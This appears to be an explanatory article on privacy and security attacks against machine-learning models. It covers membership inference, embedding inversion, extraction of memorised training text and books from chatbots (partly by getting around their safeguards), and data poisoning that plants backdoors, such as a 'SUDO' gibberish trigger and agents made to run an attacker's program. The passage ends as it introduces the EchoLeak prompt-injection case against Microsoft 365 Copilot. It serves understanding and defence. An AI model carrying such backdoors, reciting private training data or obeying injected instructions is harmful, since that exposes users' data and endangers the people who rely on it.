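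Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* describes a report that sets four requirements for a serious membership attack, including a reasonable amount of computing, and finds that no published attack meets them all. The computing required is a weak defence for small models. Each photograph model took six minutes to train, so training the 256 shadow models in the main tests one after another would take about 26 hours. An attacker may not have the computing power to train even one copy of a large language model.

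### Language models and stored embeddings

Membership inference on language models has lagged mainly because training copies of the model takes so much computation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard test would require too many models. Attacks that need less computation use the same threshold for every text, and most of them cannot distinguish a predictable passage outside the training data from a difficult one in it. A standard legal disclaimer, for instance, would look like a member whether or not the model was trained on it.

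Hayes and colleagues did train the shadow models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), though for language models far smaller than commercial ones. The likelihood-ratio attack beat guessing, but only modestly under realistic conditions. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art for image models when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

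A language model used on private data can leak that data in other ways even when membership tests against it are weak. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use AI without exposing individual users. Clio has several layers of protection but no differential privacy. Desfontaines reports on the blog *Ted is writing things* that researchers have since devised an attack, Cliopatra, to extract private information from Clio's insights.

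Text can also leak from embeddings, the lists of numbers that many AI systems store to search documents by meaning. A hospital's chatbot might convert every clinical note into an embedding and look up the closest ones when a doctor asks a question. The numbers look meaningless, so staff may protect them less carefully than the notes.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that text can be recovered from its embedding. They trained a model to guess the text, embedded the guess, and used the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. After several rounds they recovered most short passages exactly, as well as patients' names from clinical notes. The attack needs access to the system that made the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, weakened that requirement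 by translating embeddings from an unknown system into those of a familiar one. From the translated embeddings they could infer sensitive facts about the documents, but could not reliably reproduce them word for word.

Embedding inversion is closer to an ordinary database breach than the other attacks here are, because the embeddings are stored records, one for each piece of text. The hospital can restrict access to them or delete them. When it deletes the notes, it has to delete their embeddings too.

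### How far the defences help

Query limits stop only some attacks. When Shokri and colleagues had no data, they created 30,000 artificial shopping records by querying the target an average of 156 times per record. A limit could easily prevent those roughly 4.7 million queries. But an attacker who already has similar data can train the shadow models elsewhere and then query the target only once for each person. Limits also can't prevent the warfarin attack if the formula is published in a journal.

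Making a model's answers less detailed has a mixed record. Rounding the confidence scores could block the face reconstruction attack at little cost, because the attacker needs to see small improvements as the pixels change. It did much less against membership inference. Shokri and colleagues tried several changes to a model trained on the Texas hospital records, again with half of the tested records coming from the training data:

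| Change to the model | Accuracy on new patients | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 83% |
| Give only the three likeliest answers | 55% | 83% |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 55% | 81% |
| Give only the likeliest answer, without a probability | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 35% | 52% |

Regularisation discourages extreme weights during training, which reduces overfitting. A moderate amount weakened the attack more than hiding the probabilities did, and it also slightly improved the model. The amount needed to defeat the attack made the model much worse.

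Access control works well for embeddings because few people need to see them directly. It can also keep strangers from querying a hospital's model, but not the clinics invited to use it. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access where a model cannot be both private and useful. For warfarin, that would mean withholding a formula that helps doctors choose safer doses. An attacker could still guess a patient's genes, though less accurately, from published research on those genes.

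Of these defences, only differential privacy provably limits membership inference. If a model is ε-differentially private, the probability that an attack flags a person who was in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability that it would flag the same person if they had not been. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on the model can identify more than about 0.27% of members. The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% on the unprotected photograph model, 84 times the false-positive rate, so differential privacy would be guaranteed to prevent that result only if ε were below about 4.4.

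Much weaker settings may still be worth using. Desfontaines's *Paper highlight* discusses a comparison of privacy defences. Training with noise gave the best protection in practice once the researchers had tuned it to match the others' accuracy, even though its ε was 100 million, which guarantees no privacy. A hospital that relied on such a setting would have to keep testing its model against new attacks.

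## Recovering training text from ChatGPT and later models

The attacks on the warfarin and photograph models produced guesses about a person or a record. Training-data extraction from a language model can reveal more, because it can recover text word for word. It works only on text that the model has memorised, meaning text encoded in its weights. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Whether such a model legally contains the text is a separate question.

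### Three events that people call a leak

People speak of chatbots "leaking" data in three different situations, and only one of them involves memorisation:

- **A model recites training data.** Someone asks a hospital's chatbot to draft a letter, and it writes out part of a real letter about another patient.
- **A service exposes its users' chats.** A fault in the hospital's website shows one patient's conversation to another. The text comes from stored conversations, not from the model's weights.
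- **Staff paste secrets into a chatbot.** A doctor copies a patient's notes into a public chatbot to get a summary, and another company now holds the notes.

In an analytics database, too, a faulty permission can let one customer see another's file, and an employee can carelessly send a confidential spreadsheet to an outside analytics service. Access controls and rules about what staff may send out work in much the same way for both kinds of system, though staff are probably more tempted to paste confidential material into a chatbot because it accepts any text.

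Big data analytics has no close counterpart to a model reciting its training text, because a database returns a stored record only to an account with permission to read it. The nearest is the reconstruction of census records from published tables. If a chatbot company trains its next model on users' conversations, that model might also recite to a stranger the notes a doctor had entered into the chatbot.

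### Why models memorise

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to each token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this task would be to memorise every continuation in the training data.

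Models mostly learn general patterns, because one pattern helps predict many texts. But no rule of grammar predicts a phone number or a random account code, so a model can reduce its loss on such a string only by storing it. Rare strings can therefore end up in the weights of a model that shows little overfitting. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on new text, and the usual view at the time was that such models memorised very little.

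Repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Hubble* (2025) inserted sentences into training data a known number of times. With as few as four copies, models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence than to a paraphrase of it.

Larger models can store more of their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up, so the 3.6 figure is not universal.

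At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits. If its training data contained 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it could memorise only a small fraction of the data. But the limit applies to the total, so the model could still memorise a particular text. A model with 70 billion parameters could store about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby* (about 0.27 megabytes) if it stored nothing else. These figures are a rough extrapolation, because the models in the random-string tests had at most about 20 million parameters.

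### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show clearly that training text could be recovered from a large language model. They selected 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that they suspected were copied from training text, and OpenAI helped them confirm that more than 600 were exact copies. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

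Some of the strings came from a single document, but the model could still have seen them many times, because a web page can repeat a string and GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times. The researchers also found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, so a model can recite training data without an attacker.

Checking GPT-2's outputs by hand was slow, and it probably missed most of what the model had memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the search and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They chose that length by checking news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, these never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with older text, and the team doubled that number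 to be safe.

The researchers generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and found roughly 40,000 to 3 million distinct memorised passages per model. Larger models usually reproduced more memorised text. In Meta's first LLaMA family, memorised passages made up 0.29% of the 7-billion-parameter model's output and 0.79% of the 65-billion-parameter model's output.

ChatGPT at first looked much safer, reproducing memorised text at a rate of only 0.02%. OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations and refuse some requests, which hid the memorised text without removing it. When the researchers got around these safeguards, the rate rose about 150-fold, and they recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained real ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

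The 16.9% applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ordinary chats. The team confirmed passages by finding them in public collections of web text, so the confirmed details were already online, but repeating them can still be harmful. The person in the GPT-2 example had shared a phone number as the contact for a software project, not for a chatbot to repeat in any conversation.

When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it had definitely memorised, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A developer who runs this ordinary test only on the finished chatbot may therefore conclude that it has memorised almost nothing. The researchers told OpenAI about their attack 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

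### Whole books

Later researchers turned to books, partly because of copyright lawsuits and partly because extraction is easy to measure against a known text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, which is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities. If a model assigns each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%.

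Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large collection of books, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could also produce passages covering 43% of the first Harry Potter book, each with a probability of at least 50%. For the same book, the figure was 4.4% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.08% for Pythia 12B. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.12%.

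As a check, the researchers ran the test on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous quotations, which probably came from other sources in its training data.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that these downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book they recovered, counting only long passages that were nearly word for word.

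| Model | Share of the book | Cost of recovering the text | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most of the team's other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and all four models failed to continue a novel published after their training. The procedure still worked on some of the services at the end of a 90-day warning period.

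The books that models memorise best tend to be famous, with many copies and quotations online, whereas a patient's letter might appear only once. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would reproduce private letters. But as with membership inference, a low average risk does not mean that the risk is low for every person.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other texts. Cooper, who co-wrote the two book studies above, objects that the measure counted matches as short as five words and combined 100 attempts at every excerpt. Those attempts add up to roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself, so five common words can easily match by chance. Cooper also says the prompts may have given away some of the wording, but accepts that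 the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The models had evidently memorised parts of the books, but the 85–90% claim goes too far, because nobody knows whether the true share is close to 85%.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling such disputes by comparing the suspected training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens 7.5% of the time. It did the same 1.8% of the time for articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good prediction.

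The comparison also gives a test for a single passage. If k of N unseen passages score at least as high as the suspected one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the tested passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A low p is evidence that the model memorised the passage, provided the unseen passages are comparable to it.

Recitation is less common when nobody is trying to cause it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose training data is public. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When they used the openings of training documents, the share was 0.14% to 0.52%. The models also recited a good deal with no prompt, but most of that was software licences,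 code and templates.

### Compared with a stolen database

To steal the hospital's database, someone has to get in and copy a file. Investigators may find the stolen login or the unusual download, and once they know which table the thief copied, they can list the patients in it.

Extraction leaves less evidence. The attacker can use an ordinary account and send permitted queries without taking any files, so the logs show a customer asking for text. Strange prompts or very many requests might stand out, but Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests to recover one book, and three of the four services almost never refused to continue.

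Even an owner who notices the attack may be unable to tell whose data escaped. Nasr and colleagues needed nine terabytes of web text and three weeks on a large computer to check outputs from ChatGPT and other models, and the check still missed many copies. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 that the model had memorised, while the automatic check had found 70. OpenAI could have searched its own training data, so an owner that has kept both the data and the outputs can check more easily than an outsider. But finding a copied passage may not show whose data it is, because the passage may describe a patient without naming them.

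The owner also cannot promise a patient that the model will never reproduce their letter. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text is no evidence that it was missing from the training data, because a different prompt might succeed.

For a thief who wants thousands of usable records, a badly protected database is still a better target than ChatGPT, because a stolen database gives complete and searchable records. In the ChatGPT attack, the attacker could not choose which passages came out or ask for a particular person. Some of the details were also false or impossible to confirm, and about 14% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details had none that the team could verify.

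### Deduplication and output filters

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so developers can remove the duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that this cut memorised output to about a tenth.

The benefit of deduplication depends on finding the repeats. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that it helped with passages that originally occurred up to about 100 times, but not with more frequent ones, possibly because some near-copies were missed. Near-copies are common. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a tenth of the passages that occurred 32 times in one large dataset had more than 32 further near-copies. Nasr and colleagues found that coarse deduplication made little difference to memorisation in the Pythia models. A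 billion tokens of output from the 1.4-billion-parameter version contained about 811,000 different memorised passages without deduplication and 838,000 with it.

Morris and colleagues removed duplicates much more carefully. With enough training data, their models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This is encouraging for the average passage but may not hold for unusual ones. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much a model's accuracy on a text depends on having trained on that text, and reports that deduplication mostly left the most strongly memorised examples unaffected. If a hospital deduplicated its training data, the model would be less likely to reproduce a standard consent form, but a letter about one patient would gain little protection because it has no duplicates to remove.

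An output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected text and blocks any match. This can stop exact copies, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes how slightly altered copies got past the filter on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, sometimes when nobody was trying to evade it. An altered copy can still reveal private information, such as a patient's diagnosis. Anyone who has the model's weights can also run the model without the filter.

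### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the weights can store. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on every update to the weights and adds random noise. Google used this method for the whole training of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for statistics because it includes a term, δ (delta), that allows for a very small probability that the usual limit fails.

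VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. Ignoring δ, including a given example in the training data can make any outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

An example here means a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, so the protection weakens if someone's details appear in several sequences, as they do when many different websites mention that person. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Seven copies of a sequence would raise the limit from e² to e¹⁴, which is more than a million and guarantees almost nothing.

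Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model it tested had some. The price was a large loss of ability:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
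| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its privacy protections may not explain the whole gap between it and Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training recipe.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They further trained an older model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% after private training with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter ε of 8. The figure was 32.9% before the extra training, so the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics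 at the stricter setting. The losses were smaller for science articles, where the model probably already knew more of the background.

A privately trained model learned a fact only after it appeared several times in the training data. This helps protect a single patient's diagnosis, but it also keeps the model from learning about a rare side effect that only one article describes. The models tended to invent claims in place of the missing facts, which would be dangerous in a hospital.

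It takes less computation to start with an existing model and apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training on private records. This could protect the hospital's patients, but not the people in the web text the model had already learned from. It also reduces accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B sorted news articles by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% with an ε of 8. On a harder test, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 80% to 48%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more percentage points on each test.

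## Corrupting a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning changes what a model does, whereas inversion, membership inference and extraction take information out of it. If the poisoning creates a backdoor, the model's behavior changes only when the attacker's trigger appears. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text from across the web, where anyone can publish.

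Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. Larger models therefore seemed safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

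### The gibberish backdoor

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every set-up three times, which produced 72 models.

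Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended in a long run of random tokens. A model that learned to associate the trigger with random tokens would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Many behaviours that are more harmful show up reliably only after further training.

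They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(L/N).

L is the loss that training reduces, here added up over the N tokens of the text. A perplexity of 200 means the text is as unpredictable as random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 unfamiliar excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared what it wrote next. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

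With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while their other output stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed on every model. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
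- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share of the larger model's data was less than one-twentieth of that, but this did not protect the model.

The number of documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts for the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

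In other tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. In one, the team continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't rely on a large archive to cancel out the effect of a few hundred poisoned records.

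### Harmful behaviour seems to need more poison

Making a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by commercial standards. The pretraining experiments also stopped before post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They therefore did not show whether an attacker could plant a more harmful behavior that would survive in a finished product.

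In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then post-trained them on clean data as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of symbols. In another, it was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request without any further action by the attacker.

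The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter agent. An attack counted as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training data | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 10.5% |
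| 50,000 | 0.01% | – | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | – | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.00005% | 0% | – |

The smaller agents also scored zero with 250 documents. This isn't quite a fair test of the earlier figure, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the gibberish documents. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the gibberish documents, and the attack still succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. There is also little sign that the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, success was 0.6% for the smallest agent, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Single runs are noisy, so these figures aren't conclusive.

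An outsider would struggle to place half a million documents, but if someone did, the developer would have trouble noticing. On general ability tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Post-training barely weakened the file-path backdoor, and at the 0.1% dose it worked better in larger models (13% in the smallest, 52% in the middle one). Poison written as ordinary prose also worked far better than poison that imitated chat transcripts, which makes filters that look for suspicious formats less useful.

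An attacker may not need a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Anyone who asks the model about the affected topic is then at risk, including patients and doctors.

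That 0.001% is a share of the training data, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens it would be 150 million tokens. Poisoning such a model with 250 documents would not necessarily have the same effect. Unlike a meaningless trigger, a false claim about a common drug is contradicted by thousands of accurate pages, though a false claim about a rare disease might be contradicted by very few.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a milder effect when they tried to make models favour one company over a rival, for example Pfizer over Moderna. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, that gap shrank to under three percentage points, while their smallest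 model kept about 40% of the effect. The effect therefore persisted less in the larger model, the opposite of what happened with the agents. Instruction training may weaken a preference that affects ordinary answers more easily than a rule that applies only when a trigger appears, but this is a guess because the two teams used different models and training recipes.

### Getting the pages into the training data

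Writing 250 documents takes little effort. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle was always getting documents into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page is included could simply make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could tamper with some training datasets cheaply. These datasets were collections of captioned images that their curators distribute as lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them can put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with more than 400 million images each.

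The researchers bought a few expired domain names for each dataset and served only an error message from them. In six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of one dataset. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. Many developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying the articles in a predictable order. Someone could add false text to an article just before it was copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes, but the false text would remain in the copy.

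Most training text comes from neither source, so Graf and colleagues asked whether comments on ordinary web pages would reach a model. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. When they put their own text in place of the comments on downloaded copies, 71.9% of it survived the software that extracts plain text from a page. About 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

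0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they posted nothing on live websites, and some sites would block a program that tried. The filters also came from a single open-source project, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Text placed in advertisements would not have reached the training data, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

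The test comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment were many times longer, so this estimate and the 250-document result do not together show that 190,000 comments can backdoor a chatbot. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, so plausible misinformation is more likely to survive this step.

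### Attempts outside the laboratory

In *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator claimed to have done this to a real product. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for getting around chatbots' safeguards, had put text in public code repositories. They said the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which then let users bypass the model's restrictions.

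In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat the case as an established attack. Their only source is the post by the two people who say it happened, so the report adds no independent evidence. DeepSeek could check whether its training data included the text. An outsider could run the model without internet access and compare its response to the planted text with its response to similar text that nobody had posted. If both worked equally well, the planted text would be an ordinary trick for bypassing safeguards, unrelated to the training data.

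Internet access matters because of another claim by Pliny, about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By Pliny's account, the model's search tool found instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier. Some observers called the attack poisoning, according to The Stack, but the method Pliny describes is prompt injection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Alibaba could have stopped it by blocking the pages or switching off the search tool, but neither step would remove a backdoor.

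Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through expired domain names and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had a new owner and served different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. The researchers searched two image datasets, and a careful attacker would avoid obvious signs, so poisoning may be more common than the public evidence suggests.

### Fake reviews and false clicks

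People were corrupting data for profit long before they could poison language models. Sellers post fake reviews, and fraudsters use programs to click on advertisements so that advertisers pay for clicks no customer made. Someone in a hospital might add false records to make a ward's results look better.

Clean data dilutes this kind of fraud. If a product has 1,000 genuine reviews averaging 4 stars and a competitor adds 250 one-star reviews, the average drops to 3.4. With 100,000 genuine reviews, the same attack lowers it only to 3.99. More clean data gave little protection in the gibberish experiment, where 250 documents had much the same effect whether the model read 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Dilution also doesn't help when staff look up a single database record, such as a patient's allergy, but a false entry there harms only that patient.

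Analysts who find fake reviews can delete them and recalculate the average, and an advertising company can correct a bill that included false clicks. Somebody may already have acted on the wrong figure, but the deleted records don't affect later calculations.

A developer who finds the 250 documents after training has to retrain the model or try to weaken the backdoor with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The developer may also not know there is a backdoor to fix, because it has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. In analytics, by contrast, an odd average can prompt an analyst to look at the reviews behind it.

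### The usual safeguards against two attackers

In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies issued joint guidance recommending checksums, digital signatures, provenance records and access control. A checksum, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. How much these measures help depends on whether the attacker acts after the developer has stored the data, by breaking in and altering it, or before, by publishing bad pages for the developer to collect.

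| Safeguard | Attacker alters the stored dataset | Attacker publishes bad pages first |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Reveals the change, unless the attacker can replace the checksum too | Matches, because the page was already bad |
| Digital signature | Exposes a replaced file or checksum, unless the attacker has stolen the signing key | Proves only who collected the page |
| Provenance record | Helps to show what changed and when | Gives the page's source, which helps to find related pages later |
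| Access control | Keeps out most intruders and limits what staff can change | Does nothing, because the attacker never enters the system |

The four measures do little about the publisher, who breaks no rule that the developer's computers can enforce. The agencies acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a page collected straight from the web has no trusted original to compare it with.

The buyer of an expired website name falls between the two. The picture was genuine when the curator listed it, but the buyer replaced it before the user downloaded it, so a checksum from the curator would expose the swap. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied added such checks after the team warned them. The checks also reject pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. In one dataset of about 400 million images, some 175 million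 had changed within a few months of release, apparently for innocent reasons, and a strict check would reject them all.

For data from the open web, the NSA guidance also suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would stop someone who controls a single site but not someone who can post on thousands. It would also discard much of the information that appears in only one place. Another measure is to remove statistically unusual examples before training. This should catch random gibberish, but probably not a false medical claim written in the style of a textbook.

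The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that they lose their effect on the model. The 250-document result, published five months later, undermines this advice, at least for simple backdoors. The agencies propose creating some of the extra data by slightly varying existing examples, but this would also copy any poison the developer hasn't found.

Monitoring may not reveal a problem after release either. According to the guidance, a gradual loss of accuracy probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt loss suggests an attack. A backdoored model may show neither, because its accuracy on ordinary requests never falls.

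The agencies advise organisations that can't examine their data properly not to use web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital could follow that advice when it fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it would have more trouble avoiding a base model that another company trained on the web. The agencies suggest asking the supplier to certify that its data contained no known poison, but a supplier that hadn't found the 250 documents could still honestly sign.

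Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend controlling what a model can do once it is in use. An agent that needs a person's approval before it runs an unfamiliar program can't easily carry out their attack, whatever it learned in training. Least privilege, an old computer security control, also limits the damage. Neither control would stop a poisoned chatbot from telling a patient the wrong dose, because answering a question requires no extra permission.

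## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Prompt injection, unlike data poisoning, works through text that a model reads while somebody is using it. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. By emailing an employee, an outsider could have made Copilot send confidential company data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking anything.

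### How EchoLeak worked

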